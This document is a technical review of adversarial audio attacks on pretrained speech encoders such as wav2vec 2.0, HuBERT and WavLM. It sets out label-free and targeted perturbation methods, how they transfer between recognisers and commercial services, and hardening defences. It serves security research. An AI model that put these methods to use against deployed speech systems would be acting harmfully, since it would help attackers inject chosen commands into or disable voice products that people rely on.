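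Results conflict on which layers of wav2vec 2.0 carry the most speaker information. *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) reports that speaker probes peak in the early layers and sometimes in the last. Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, averaged each layer over a whole recording, applied CCA and found that speaker information was strongest in the final layers. The different measures may explain the disagreement. Either way, a developer can't assume that the upper layers have lost speaker information.

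The 2025 probing study also found that vectors vary with the speaker and with the phoneme along largely perpendicular directions. In principle, a perturbation can therefore move a vector along the phoneme directions and leave the speaker information almost unchanged.

### The labels matter more than the loss

HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in both their loss and the source of their targets. To separate the two effects, Huo and Dunbar built a hybrid that kept HuBERT's cluster labels but used wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss. They trained the hybrid and an ordinary HuBERT for two rounds of 250,000 updates each. The second round of labels had a much larger effect than swapping the loss. The word correlation rose from about 0.60, at layers 6 and 7, to about 0.66, at layer 9, and fell much less in the final layers, which also carried less speaker information. A wav2vec 2.0 trained for 500,000 updates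 still resembled the first-round models, so longer training doesn't explain the change. A third round raised the word correlation again.

Tanibata and colleagues saw the same shift with phonemes. The best layer of their HuBERT was the fifth after 250,000 updates on labels from acoustic measurements, and the ninth after the same number of updates on second-round labels. Their HuBERT processed only 4.4 million audio samples per update, about a tenth of what Huo and Dunbar used to match the original training, so its exact scores may not apply to the released model, even though the shift appeared in both experiments.

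This is relevant to which encoders are likely to share flaws. If the labels shape the layers more than the loss does, HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, which took their labels from the same HuBERT Base, should resemble each other more than either resembles wav2vec 2.0. This is an extrapolation, because both experiments used base-sized models. It has some support from the CCA comparison by Pasad and colleagues, in which HuBERT and WavLM both concentrate phoneme and word information towards higher layers than wav2vec 2.0 does.

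### SUPERB and what a frozen encoder is worth

To compare encoders across tasks, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021), in *SUPERB*, froze each encoder and trained a small "head", or downstream model, for each of ten tasks. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024) describes the result as the most widely used benchmark for speech foundation models. Since the last layer isn't always the best, the head usually receives a weighted sum of all of them:

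hₜ = Σ wₗ hₜˡ

Here hₜˡ is the vector from layer l at position t, and training sets the weights wₗ together with the head. In a base model, l runs from 0 (the input to the first Transformer layer) to 12, so there are thirteen weights. For keyword spotting, the head is one linear layer with 12 outputs, one for each of ten keywords plus "silence" and "unknown". It maps 768 numbers to 12, so it has 768 × 12 + 12 = 9,228 parameters, compared with about 95 million in the encoder. Transcription uses a larger head, a recurrent network with two layers of 1,024 units.

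By the same formula, if an attack moves the output of layer l by dₜˡ, the head's input moves by Σ wₗ dₜˡ, so products with different weights receive different mixtures of the same damage. The weights are a rough guide to how much each layer matters. Pasad and colleagues ranked the layers by learned weight and by how well each performed alone, and the two rankings had a mean correlation of only 0.66. Ranking the layers by CCA with word identity instead of by weight raised the correlation to 0.90, even though that measure doesn't take the task into account. For three of the models they tested, the best single layer beat the weighted sum at transcription by a relative 4 to 9%. A developer who follows that result will build a product that takes all its features from one layer.

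Yang and colleagues compared the encoders with filterbank features, which use a fixed formula to measure the energy in a series of frequency bands and need no training. Lower scores are better in the first three rows, and higher scores are better in the last two.

| Task and measure | Filterbanks | wav2vec 2.0 Base | HuBERT Base | HuBERT Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription without a language model, WER | 23.18% | 6.43% | 6.42% | 3.62% |
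| Speaker verification, equal error rate | 9.56% | 6.02% | 5.11% | 5.98% |
| Diarization, error rate | 10.05% | 6.08% | 5.88% | 5.75% |
| Keyword spotting, accuracy | 8.63% | 96.23% | 96.30% | 95.29% |
| Speaker identification, accuracy | under 0.1% | 75.18% | 81.42% | 90.33% |

The last two rows overstate the benefit because their heads are linear, and a linear head can do almost nothing with filterbanks. On the first three tasks, whose non-linear heads can make up for weak features, HuBERT Base still removes 72% of the transcription errors, 47% of the verification errors and 41% of the diarization errors.

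Pretraining doesn't guarantee a gain. Several other pretrained encoders in the comparison did worse than filterbanks at speaker verification, including TERA, which had an equal error rate of 15.89%. Developers therefore have a reason to choose from a short list of files, so a flaw in any of those files would affect more systems. A larger model isn't always better, since HuBERT Large did worse than HuBERT Base on speaker verification and keyword spotting. Chen and colleagues later reported that WavLM Large beat HuBERT Large on 14 downstream tasks.

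### How many systems use these files

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download models, displays each model's download count for the previous month. Its *wavlm large* page showed 484,096 downloads on 22 August 2026. The other figures come from Facebook's *Hubert-Base* page, a mirror of Facebook's *wav2vec2-xls-r-300m* page, and the *hubert-large-ls960-ft* entry in the catalogue of Mixpeek, a vendor. XLS-R is a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0, and the Mixpeek entry is for HuBERT Large fine-tuned for transcription.

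| Checkpoint | Date | Downloads in a month | Listed fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT Large, fine-tuned | June 2026 | about 581,000 | |
| WavLM Large | August 2026 | 484,096 | |
| XLS-R 300M | December 2025 | 163,892 | 773 |
| HuBERT Base | January 2025 | 149,155 | 73 |

The four figures come from dates too far apart to support a ranking, and the vendor's figure is the weakest. HuBERT Base and XLS-R had similar download counts, but XLS-R had more than ten times as many models listed as derived from it, so download counts are a poor guide to the number of derived models. HuBERT Base also had 100 "Spaces", which are applications hosted on the same site.

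These figures don't measure how many products contain an encoder or how many people use those products. A company may download a file once and put it in an application with a million users, while an automated test may download the file again on every run. The list of descendants leaves out models that companies keep private. Copies published elsewhere are counted separately, including a re-upload of WavLM Large from another Hugging Face account, with 16 monthly downloads, and Vokra's conversion of the fine-tuned HuBERT Large to another file format, with 9. Microsoft also offers WavLM Base+ through its own Foundry catalogue.

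Some developers may use WavLM Large without ever looking at its page, since the documentation of SpeechBrain, a toolkit for building speech systems, shows how to load it by its repository name, "microsoft/wavlm-large".

These encoders are still used in 2026, both in research on speech search and phonetics and in detectors of synthetic voices. Huo and Dunbar also name speech-aware language models, which process text and speech together, as a use. These models need speech as tokens, which are units from a fixed list. Tokens can be made by clustering an encoder's features, as HuBERT's developers did to make training labels, and using each frame's cluster number as its token. A flaw that changes the cluster numbers then changes the language model's input. New encoders of the same design are still appearing, such as CoML's *hubert-base-mmsulab*, a HuBERT with 94.4 million parameters trained on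 a different collection of recordings.

### Three degrees of sharing

All products that use the released WavLM Large frozen have identical encoder weights, whatever their task. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) analyses "microsoft/wavlm-large", the same model used in SpeechBrain's example, so its measurements apply to any system that follows the example and leaves the encoder frozen. Converting the file to another format doesn't change the weights unless the conversion also rounds them to save space.

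Other systems have weights that **descend from the same checkpoint** but have changed by very different amounts. VasilisAsim's *wavlm-finetuned-TESS* lists WavLM Base+ as its base and was trained for only 700 more steps, so most of it is probably close to the original. When Pasad and colleagues compared wav2vec 2.0 before and after fine-tuning for transcription, the higher layers had changed most. They then replaced the top one to three layers with random weights before fine-tuning. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, replacing three layers lowered the word error rate from 49.0% to 44.1%. A developer who copies this method discards the public weights of those layers and starts from the ones below. Some systems start with only part of the checkpoint. FaST-VGS, a model trained on speech paired with images, uses wav2vec 2.0's convolutional layers unchanged but only eight of its twelve Transformer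 layers, which were then trained further.

The loosest connection is **a shared training method**. The HuBERT models that Tanibata and colleagues and Huo and Dunbar pretrained have the same design as the released HuBERT Base and were trained on the same 960 hours of audiobooks, but they started from new random weights. HuBERT Large and WavLM Large are also connected this way, and their labels came from a common source. A product described only as using "a HuBERT-based encoder" could fall under any of these cases.

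## One perturbation method against nine speech tasks

A company that builds on a public encoder can keep its downstream model private, so outsiders may not know whether the model transcribes calls, recognises callers or detects their mood. Wu and colleagues were the first to test how much protection this secrecy gives. They froze wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, added downstream models for nine SUPERB tasks, and attacked them with perturbations made using only an encoder.

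### Moving the features without a label

The attacker doesn't know how a product weights the encoder's layers, so the method averages all the layer outputs with equal weights. Let z(x) be that average for a recording x. The attack looks for the added sound δ that moves the average as far as possible:

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖, while the size of δ stays within ε

The formula needs no task label. The software follows the gradient of this distance in small steps and trims any change that exceeds the bound. This kind of attack has to start from a slightly disturbed copy, because the distance is at its minimum at δ = 0 and the gradient gives no direction to move in.

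Weighting the layers equally is a guess. If a product takes all its features from layer 9, an attack on the average may spend much of its effort on layers the product ignores.

Each recording gets its own perturbation δ, and SUPERB's transcription, intent, speaker and emotion tasks use four different collections of recordings. The experiment therefore shows that one method works on many tasks, but not that a single altered recording can break several products at once, although the method gives some reason to expect that.

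For each test, Wu and colleagues picked 100 recordings at random and ran the experiment three times. As a control, they added random Gaussian noise at the same strength relative to the speech.

### Transcription and spoken commands

The table gives the WER of the transcription systems built on each encoder.

| Added sound | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise of equal strength | 0.5% or less | 0.5% or less |
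| Perturbation made on the other encoder | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| Perturbation made on the same encoder | 19.2% | 26.8% |

The noise and the perturbations have the same strength, so the difference in damage comes from the shape of the added waveform. A developer who tests a product only with random noise would learn almost nothing about this attack.

At a WER of 19% or 27%, a transcript is unreliable, but most of its words are intact. The perturbations did more damage to intent classification, in which the system has to identify the action, object and location in a spoken command such as "turn on the kitchen lights". Accuracy fell from 100% to 55.7% with wav2vec 2.0 and to 69.7% with HuBERT. If the three runs drew different recordings, that is 167 and 209 correct answers out of 300, a gap too wide for sampling error to explain. HuBERT was therefore less robust than wav2vec 2.0 on transcription but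 more robust on intent classification.

### Limits of the experiment

The clean scores are too high for a random sample. On the full intent test, Yang and colleagues measured 92.35% accuracy for wav2vec 2.0 Base and 95.28% for the large version. Even at 95.28%, the chance of classifying 100 randomly chosen recordings correctly is under 1%, so Wu and colleagues probably drew from recordings that the systems already handled correctly. This is a reasonable way to isolate the effect of an attack, but the results then measure the share of correct answers that the attack ruins, not the accuracy a product would have under attack. Recordings that a system gets right may also be easier than average, so the attack could do more harm to a random sample.

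It is also hard to say how quiet the perturbations were. Wu and colleagues don't give the value of ε, the unit of their noise ratio or the size of the encoder they used. They did run an XAB test, in which a listener hears a sound X and decides which of two others, A or B, is the same as X. Five listeners each judged 36 pairs and were right 58.89% of the time (106 of 180 judgements). Wu and colleagues conclude that the altered recordings are hard to tell from the originals.

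That seems fair, but the changes weren't inaudible. Pure guessing would give 90 correct answers on average, and 106 or more only about 1% of the time. If the listeners sometimes heard a real difference and guessed the rest of the time, they heard it in about 18% of the trials. But a direct comparison with the original is a demanding test for an attacker to pass, and someone who hears only the altered recording can't make that comparison.

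The altered audio went into the encoder as a file. Nobody played it through a loudspeaker and re-recorded it in a room, where echoes and the microphone would change the waveform. The results therefore apply most directly to services that accept uploaded audio.

The attack is also untargeted, meaning that it pushes the features away from those of the original recording. In principle, an attacker could instead pull them towards those of a chosen recording. For image encoders, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) claims the first targeted attack on a pretrained encoder. Wu and colleagues call their own work preliminary.

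### The same idea on more recordings

*Dimensionality-Aware Anomaly Detection in Learned Representations of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Arcos-Holzinger, Erfani and colleagues, 2026) later provided results for the missing noise levels. It tested two attacks on transcription systems built on the base versions of WavLM and wav2vec 2.0, using 918 audiobook recordings. The first attack pushed the encoder's last-layer features away from their clean values, again without labels. The second used the correct transcript to try to raise the transcription loss. The clean WER was 4%, and the table shows how many percentage points each attack added.

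| Encoder and SNR | Label-free attack | Attack using the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base, 20 dB | 47 | 20 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 20 dB | 51 | 5 |
| WavLM Base, 30 dB | 14 | 8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base, 30 dB | 10 | 2 |

Gaussian noise at 30 dB had no measurable effect, and a competing voice added one point. WavLM was pretrained to ignore added voices, but this gave it no clear advantage against either attack.

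The label-free attack surprisingly did better than the one that used the transcript, most likely because this particular transcript-based attack was weak. Knowing the transcript can't be a disadvantage, since an attacker can always ignore it and run the label-free attack. The result still shows that an attacker can seriously degrade transcription without knowing the correct transcript.

### Speaker and emotion tasks

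In *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026) compared four tasks on full test sets, always at 30 dB. Their attacker is stronger than the one in Wu and colleagues' experiment because it also has access to the downstream model and its layer weights. They ran four attacks on each recording and counted the system as correct only if all four failed.

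One of the four attacks changes the features as much as possible without regard to the answer. It resembles the method of Wu and colleagues but uses the product's real layer weights instead of equal ones. Mousavi and colleagues report this attack's results separately only for a version of wav2vec 2.0 Large that they had hardened by further training. The table gives accuracy for the ordinary and the hardened encoder.

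| Task | Ordinary, clean | Ordinary, all four attacks | Hardened, clean | Hardened, feature attack only | Hardened, all four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword spotting | 95.2% | 5.5% | 92.3% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| Intent | 94.1% | 2.7% | 91.6% | 84.6% | 66.7% |
| Speaker identification | 87.6% | 0.5% | 83.6% | 51.8% | 37.7% |
| Emotion | 67.5% | 0.8% | 64.0% | 44.3% | 29.6% |

With the ordinary encoder, all four tasks failed almost completely. HuBERT Large and WavLM Large were no better, with accuracies between 0.7% and 7.5%. An emotion system guessing at random among its four answers would score about 25%, so an accuracy of 0.8% means the attack steered it to a wrong answer almost every time.

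Differences between the tasks appear on the hardened encoder. The feature attack alone removes 38% of the correct answers in speaker identification and 31% in emotion recognition, but 17% in keyword spotting and only 8% in intent classification. Tasks that depend on the voice lose more correct answers here than tasks that depend on the words. A company that uses a shared encoder to recognise speakers therefore can't assume an attack is harmless because it has little effect on transcripts or commands.

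Knowing the downstream model also helps the attacker more on some tasks than others. On intent classification, the hardened system keeps 84.6% accuracy against the feature attack but only 68.3% against an attack aimed at the classifier's decision boundaries. Keeping the downstream model secret may therefore help somewhat, at least with a hardened encoder.

### Why unrelated tasks fail together

The explanation is easiest to see with a linear downstream model. Such a model divides the feature space into regions, one for each answer, with flat boundaries between them. Let m be the distance from a recording's features to the nearest boundary, and r the movement that the perturbation causes. Mousavi and colleagues show that the answer can't change as long as

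‖r‖ < m

Suppose the features are 2 units from the nearest boundary. Moving them 1.5 units in any direction leaves the answer unchanged. Moving them 3 units straight towards the boundary changes the answer, but moving them 3 units at 60 degrees to that line doesn't, because it brings them only 3 × cos 60° = 1.5 units closer to the boundary. An attacker who can't see the boundaries can still make the distance moved, r, large, which makes the features more likely to cross one.

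Every downstream model has its own boundaries, but moving the shared layers moves the input of all of them.

If this explanation is right, making the layers move less should protect every task, including those nobody considered when hardening the encoder. To test this, Mousavi and colleagues trained each encoder further on 100 hours of unlabelled speech. They repeatedly searched for the perturbation that moved its layers most and adjusted the weights to reduce that movement, with extra emphasis on the layers that moved furthest. A second term in the loss kept the features of clean speech close to their original values. They then froze the encoder and trained ordinary downstream models on clean recordings.

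Accuracy under attack rose for all 12 combinations of encoder and task, by 46.4 percentage points on average, while clean accuracy fell by 2.1 points. Steadying only the last layer gave 21.7 points less protection, as one would expect when the downstream models draw on all the layers. (The hardened columns in the table also include a second step, which retrains the downstream model to widen its margins and adds another 4 points.)

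Reducing feature movement is not enough by itself, however, because a classifier needs features that change with the input. When Mousavi and colleagues removed the term that preserved clean features, the movement in wav2vec 2.0 fell by 93% instead of 82%, but the gain in accuracy under attack shrank from 43.8 points to 13.5.

With ordinary noise, too, a larger movement in the features does not always mean more harm to the task. In *Quieter Than the Room*, Kovalev and Manocha (2026) added everyday sounds to recordings and ran them through eight frozen encoders, including versions of HuBERT and WavLM. When a sound covered the whole recording, the sounds that moved the features more also tended to do more harm. But when they placed the same sounds either in the speech or in the pauses, at an SNR of 30 dB, sounds in the pauses nearly always moved the features more, while sounds during speech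 usually did more harm to transcription, intent and speaker verification. At 20 dB, continuous sounds raised the WER by 5.6 points during speech and by 0.5 in pauses. Placement mattered less in emotion recognition.

An attack that only maximises distance may therefore waste some of its limited perturbation on pauses, or on directions in the encoder's representation that a given downstream model ignores.

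### When the attacker has the wrong encoder

The weakest attacks in Wu and colleagues' experiment used perturbations made on one encoder against a system built on the other. Perturbations made on HuBERT raised the WER of the wav2vec 2.0 system to 5.5%, a little over a quarter of the damage done by an attacker with the system's own encoder. Those made on wav2vec 2.0 raised the HuBERT system's WER to only 1.9%, or 7% of the damage done using HuBERT itself. Wu and colleagues found surrogate attacks on downstream tasks relatively weak in general.

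This limits what the experiment can show about shared flaws. Judging by this test, a perturbation made on one encoder does much less harm to products built on a separately trained one, even if the two encoders have similar designs. An attacker therefore has to find out which checkpoint a product uses or prepare a perturbation for each popular one, which would not cover a private encoder with its own weights.

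The weak transfer may be partly due to the method, which used a single surrogate and took no steps to make the perturbation work on other models. Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, shifted the features of HuBERT and several other front ends at the same time. On one English test set, seven recognisers that were not used to make the perturbations had WERs of 20 to 64%, up from 2 to 4% on clean speech. The added sound was much louder, at an SNR of about 16 dB, which is more than 20 times the power allowed at 30 dB. Gaussian noise at a similar level left the WER of all seven below 7%.

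## Adversarial audio that transfers between separately pretrained recognisers

To make a voice assistant unlock a door, an attacker needs a targeted attack, which makes the recogniser output a sentence the attacker chose. Until 2022, most evidence suggested that targeted attacks on speech recognisers worked only on the network the attacker had optimised against. Olivier and colleagues then made targeted examples on two public recognisers and tried them on others, including HuBERT-XLarge, which produced text close to the attacker's sentences.

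### Why earlier targeted attacks did not transfer

*SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech and speaker recognition, reports a transfer experiment in which adversarial examples optimised on one recogniser were unlikely to work on another, even if both had the same architecture, settings, training data and random seed. The survey attributes this to GPU calculations, which are not perfectly repeatable, so two identical training runs can produce different decision boundaries. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) reports the same finding for copies of DeepSpeech2, an older recogniser, that differ only in their random seed.

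The survey concluded that attacks requiring a model's weights posed little threat to commercial recognisers, whose weights outsiders can't see. The one partial exception was CommanderSong, an attack made on the open-source recogniser Kaldi. It also worked on a commercial service from the Chinese company iFlytek, possibly because iFlytek was using a fine-tuned version of the same Kaldi model.

Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, investigated what limits transfer between recognisers. On DeepSpeech, transfer stayed at 0% whatever they changed, so they built a recogniser simple enough for differences in transfer to show. It had about 250,000 parameters and recognised the spoken digits from one to nine. They trained five copies in the same way, made 4,050 targeted examples, and counted how often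 an example made on one copy produced the attacker's digit on another. They then changed one factor at a time to see how it affected transfer.

| Version of the small recogniser | Targeted examples that transferred |
|---|---|
| Original | 42% |
| Acoustic measurements (MFCCs) replaced by learned layers | 60% |
| Recurrent layer replaced by a convolutional one | 88% |
| One label per recording instead of a sequence of letters | 99% |
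| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| Longer sequences of words | 4% |

Long outputs are hard for an attacker to transfer because every letter has to be correct. If each letter of a 40-letter sentence transfers with a probability of 98%, independently of the others, the whole sentence transfers with a probability of 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 45%. At 90% per letter, this drops to 1.5%.

Two of these obstacles don't apply to recognisers built on HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0, which process the waveform with learned layers and usually have no recurrent layer. But these recognisers output whole sentences and have at least 95 million parameters, and transfer tends to be harder with larger models. These results alone therefore gave little reason to expect targeted attacks to transfer between such recognisers.

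### Making one perturbation work on several networks

A perturbation has 16,000 adjustable numbers for each second of sound, which is plenty of freedom to exploit accidents of one network's training. It can then work perfectly on the surrogate and fail everywhere else, much as a model can memorise its training data. Olivier and colleagues reduced this overfitting by optimising against two surrogates at once:

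minimise L₁(x + δ, ŷ) + L₂(x + δ, ŷ) + c‖δ‖², while the size of δ stays within ε

L₁ and L₂ are the two surrogates' losses for the attacker's sentence ŷ, and the constant c sets how strongly the method favours quiet perturbations. A perturbation that relies on a quirk of the first surrogate lowers L₁ but leaves L₂ high, so the optimisation favours perturbations that lower both losses.

They also left on dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal values to zero at each step. Developers normally turn it off after training, but leaving it on during an attack means the perturbation is optimised against a slightly different network at every step and can't depend on any small group of internal values. They used a third recogniser to help decide when to stop optimising, just as developers use held-out data to stop training before a model overfits.

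Wu and colleagues had used none of these techniques in their test of transfer between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT.

### Results on 12 other recognisers

Olivier and colleagues altered 85 LibriSpeech recordings at an SNR of 30 dB and tested them on 12 other recognisers. The table gives the targeted success rate for some of these recognisers.

| Recogniser tested | Pretraining audio | Targeted success |
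|---|---|---|
| HuBERT-XLarge | Audiobooks | 80.9% |
| WavLM-Base | Audiobooks | 21.7% |
| A wav2vec 2.0 model | Common Voice | 19.7% |
| Four recognisers | No self-supervised pretraining | 7.5% or less |

These figures are averages of a score that gives partial credit, based on the word error rate between the output and the attacker's sentence. They don't show how many recordings produced the exact sentence. An average of 80.9% over 85 recordings could include many perfect results and a few complete failures, or a wrong word in almost every sentence. The second case would be less useful to someone trying to trigger an exact command.

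The main gap, between HuBERT-XLarge and WavLM-Base, is real, because the standard error for an average of 85 scores between 0 and 100% can't be much above 5 points. The 2-point difference between WavLM-Base and the Common Voice model could easily be chance.

HuBERT-XLarge's score fell from 80.9% to 63.9% without its language model. A language model can help the attack because it corrects damaged words towards likely English, and the attacker's sentence is also English. If the perturbation produces most of a word's letters, the language model can supply the rest.

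The result overturned the claim that targeted transfer between large recognisers is practically impossible, but it doesn't show that any pretrained recogniser is an easy target. On average, an attacker could make WavLM-Base transcribe about a fifth of the chosen words. The experiment didn't involve a commercial service or a loudspeaker. Olivier and colleagues later presented the work at a 2023 workshop under the title *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models*.

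### Whether pretraining is the cause

The four recognisers that resisted the attack may differ from HuBERT in more than their lack of pretraining, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Olivier and colleagues therefore ran an ablation in which only the pretraining varied. If the architecture or the labelled recordings caused the transfer, adversarial examples should transfer just as well between recognisers trained from scratch.

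Olivier and colleagues conclude that self-supervised pretraining is the main reason adversarial audio transfers between recognisers, and that both the surrogate and the target must be pretrained this way. The attacks did not transfer between recognisers trained from scratch on the same transcripts, so shared transcripts alone cannot explain why recognisers fail together.

The ablation's results are scored by character, and a score below about 20% is no better than chance because two unrelated English sentences already share many letters in the same order. The table's columns are the surrogates, as its header and the paper's text make clear, although the caption swaps the rows and columns. Following the caption would reverse any conclusion about which models are the best surrogates.

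### The case for overlapping features

Olivier and colleagues attribute the result to what each training task requires. A recogniser trained only on transcripts needs enough information to spell the words. Several acoustic cues often point to the same letter, so two recognisers can reach the same accuracy using different cues. A perturbation that fakes the cues one recogniser uses may have no effect on the other. Predicting hidden speech is more demanding. The network benefits from learning almost anything about the sound that helps it fill the gap, so separately trained networks should learn many of the same features.

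Suppose speech contains 100 usable features, and each of two recognisers picks 20 at random. On average they share 20 × 20 ÷ 100 = 4 features, so a perturbation that fakes all the features the first recogniser uses fakes only a fifth of those the second uses. If each picks 80, they share 80 × 80 ÷ 100 = 64 on average, or four fifths. Real networks don't choose features at random, but the example shows why learning more features could make attacks transfer better, even if nobody designed the networks to be alike.

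The ablation is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because Olivier and colleagues never measured how much the features of two recognisers overlap. One could measure the similarity of many pairs of models, for instance with the CCA method that Pasad and colleagues used, and check whether attacks transfer better between the more similar pairs. Even that might not settle the question, because two models can be similar overall and still differ in the features that a small perturbation exploits.

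A rival explanation is that the encoders had similar training data. Most well-known encoders learned from audiobooks, so they may have picked up the same accidental patterns, whatever the training task. Two results fit this explanation. The wav2vec 2.0 model pretrained on Common Voice, a collection of short recordings by volunteers, was a poor target. When Olivier and colleagues used a Common Voice model as the surrogate, attacks on models from the LibriSpeech family succeeded only 8 to 12% of the time, below the level expected by chance. If masked prediction alone produced shared weaknesses, both attacks should have done better.

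But shared audiobooks aren't enough either, since the attack scored only 21.7% on WavLM-Base. Olivier and colleagues list this model as pretrained on Libri-Light, while Chen and colleagues say the plain Base version was pretrained on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, but both collections consist of LibriVox audiobooks. WavLM-Base is also far smaller than HuBERT-XLarge and was trained on recordings with other voices mixed in, so the low score could have several causes.

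The most defensible reading is that self-supervised pretraining makes targeted transfer possible and that similar data then makes it stronger. Separating the two effects would take at least four encoders of the same size, one for each combination of two pretraining tasks and two speech collections that don't overlap. If the task matters more, attacks should transfer better between encoders that share only the task than between encoders that share only the data, and the opposite result would suggest that the data matters more.

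A company could partly protect itself by pretraining on its own recordings if adversarial audio transfers because of the pretraining data, but this would achieve much less if the pretraining task is the cause.

### Transfer within the family, but not to Whisper

*Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer with a very different attack. This untargeted attack disturbs live speech, so it must generate the perturbation before the speaker says the words it will cover. A language model predicts the next words from those already spoken, and a second network uses the prediction and the earlier sound to generate three seconds of noise at an SNR of 20 dB.

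Xie and colleagues generated perturbations using either wav2vec 2.0 Large or HuBERT Large, then tested them on both models and on OpenAI's Whisper-small, which was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed audio instead of by masked prediction. The table gives the WER averaged over 12 combinations of the attacker's initial listening time and computation time.

| Perturbation made on | WER on the same model | WER on the other encoder | WER on Whisper-small |
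|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 21.4% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| HuBERT Large | 19.2% | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| No perturbation | about 2% | about 2% | about 4% |

The perturbations kept much of their effect when transferred between the two self-supervised encoders, with WER reaching as high as 19%. These averages cover whole recordings, although the perturbations lasted only three seconds. In the strongest case, the median WER within those three seconds was 56%. White noise of the same strength raised the WER of the wav2vec 2.0 system by no more than 0.2 points.

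The attack barely affected Whisper-small. Two other versions also failed on it: one replaced the guessed words with a transcript of the upcoming words, and the other used a single fixed perturbation for every recording. The fixed perturbation did transfer from wav2vec 2.0 to HuBERT, where it raised the WER to 8.5%. Even the simplest version of the attack therefore exploited a weakness that the two encoders share.

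Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. The wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT systems use connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which scores a symbol for each frame and then merges repeats. Whisper bases each piece of its transcript partly on what it has already produced, so it can use context to recover a damaged word. It also takes a spectrogram as input, which shows the energy at each frequency over time, instead of the raw waveform.

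These are plausible reasons, but the experiment can't separate them from the effect of pretraining, because Whisper differs from the other two models in its input, decoder, training task and data. The result fits the feature-overlap hypothesis, since only the recogniser trained without masked prediction resisted the attack, but Whisper's decoder alone could explain it equally well. A CTC recogniser trained from scratch would have been a useful fourth model.

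Wav2vec 2.0 was the better surrogate in this experiment, whereas Wu and colleagues and Olivier and colleagues found HuBERT better. Xie and colleagues suggest that wav2vec 2.0's contrastive loss produces features whose weak points are more general, but they say they have no definitive test of this. Part of the explanation is that the wav2vec 2.0 perturbations were already stronger on their own model. After subtracting the errors on clean speech, they kept 48% of their effect on the other encoder, compared with 37% for HuBERT's. Leaving out one of the 12 combinations, in which the HuBERT perturbations almost completely failed to transfer, narrows this to 47% against 41%. Since the two earlier experiments also favoured HuBERT, there is little reason to treat either encoder as the more dangerous surrogate in general.

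### Using an encoder's features to reach other recognisers

If encoders learn features that many recognisers depend on, an attacker could use an encoder to guide the attack even when the target isn't built on one. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, Jin, Su and colleagues (2025) added a second goal to three existing attacks on DeepSpeech2. The altered recording had to make DeepSpeech2 output the attacker's sentence and also resemble a real recording of that sentence in the features of one WavLM layer. They tested 200 recordings on two commercial services, from Alibaba and iFlytek, and on Whisper-large-v3.

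The table shows how often at least half of the characters in the transcript were wrong, before and after adding the WavLM features. (Strictly, Jin and colleagues required more than half.)

| Existing attack | Alibaba | iFlytek | Whisper-large-v3 | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 12.5% → 38.5% | 26.0% → 62.0% | 29.5% → 60.0% | 8.8 → 8.8 dB |
| Y&S | 22.0% → 40.5% | 36.5% → 64.5% | 38.5% → 60.0% | 7.6 → 8.1 dB |
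| FAAG | 5.0% → 27.5% | 20.5% → 41.0% | 10.5% → 42.0% | 15.0 → 13.1 dB |

Success rose in all nine cases. Louder noise can't explain the gains in the first two rows, where the SNR stayed the same or improved slightly. In the third row, the noise became about 1.6 times as powerful, which may account for some of the gain.

Whisper was therefore not immune to transferred attacks, though the conditions were much harsher than in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. At 8.8 dB, the added sound has about 13 times the power it has at 20 dB. An automatic sound-quality rating system gave the C&W recordings 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5, with or without the WavLM features, so listeners would notice that something was wrong. Although the attacker chose a target sentence, Jin and colleagues counted only errors on the three outside systems and left targeted transfer to future work.

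WavLM's lower layers helped more than its upper ones, and WavLM helped more than HuBERT or wav2vec 2.0. Jin and colleagues think the lower layers describe basic properties of sound that every recogniser has to use, while the upper layers depend more on how a particular model was trained. If so, some of the overlap between recognisers does not come from masked prediction, because neither DeepSpeech2 nor Whisper was trained that way. Alternatively, making a recording match another in the lowest layers may mix in some of the other recording's sound, and at this volume a recogniser might be transcribing a blend of two sentences.

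Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, changed a recording's WavLM Large features instead of adding noise to its waveform. They then turned the result back into speech with a vocoder, a network that generates sound from features. They chose the changes by how badly Whisper-small transcribed the new speech, and tested the same files on other recognisers. The word error rate was 75% on Whisper-small itself, 53% on Whisper-large, 40% on a HuBERT recogniser and 42% on a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser. Most of the ordinary waveform attacks they tried from the same starting point had little effect on the HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 recognisers.

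These perturbations transferred between Whisper and the self-supervised family, in the opposite direction from the attempt by Xie and colleagues. Transfer between the two kinds of recogniser therefore seems to depend on the attack as well as the target's architecture. This doesn't imply that Whisper has learned the same features as HuBERT, because the attack searched in a space supplied by a WavLM encoder and may have favoured changes that matter to models like WavLM.

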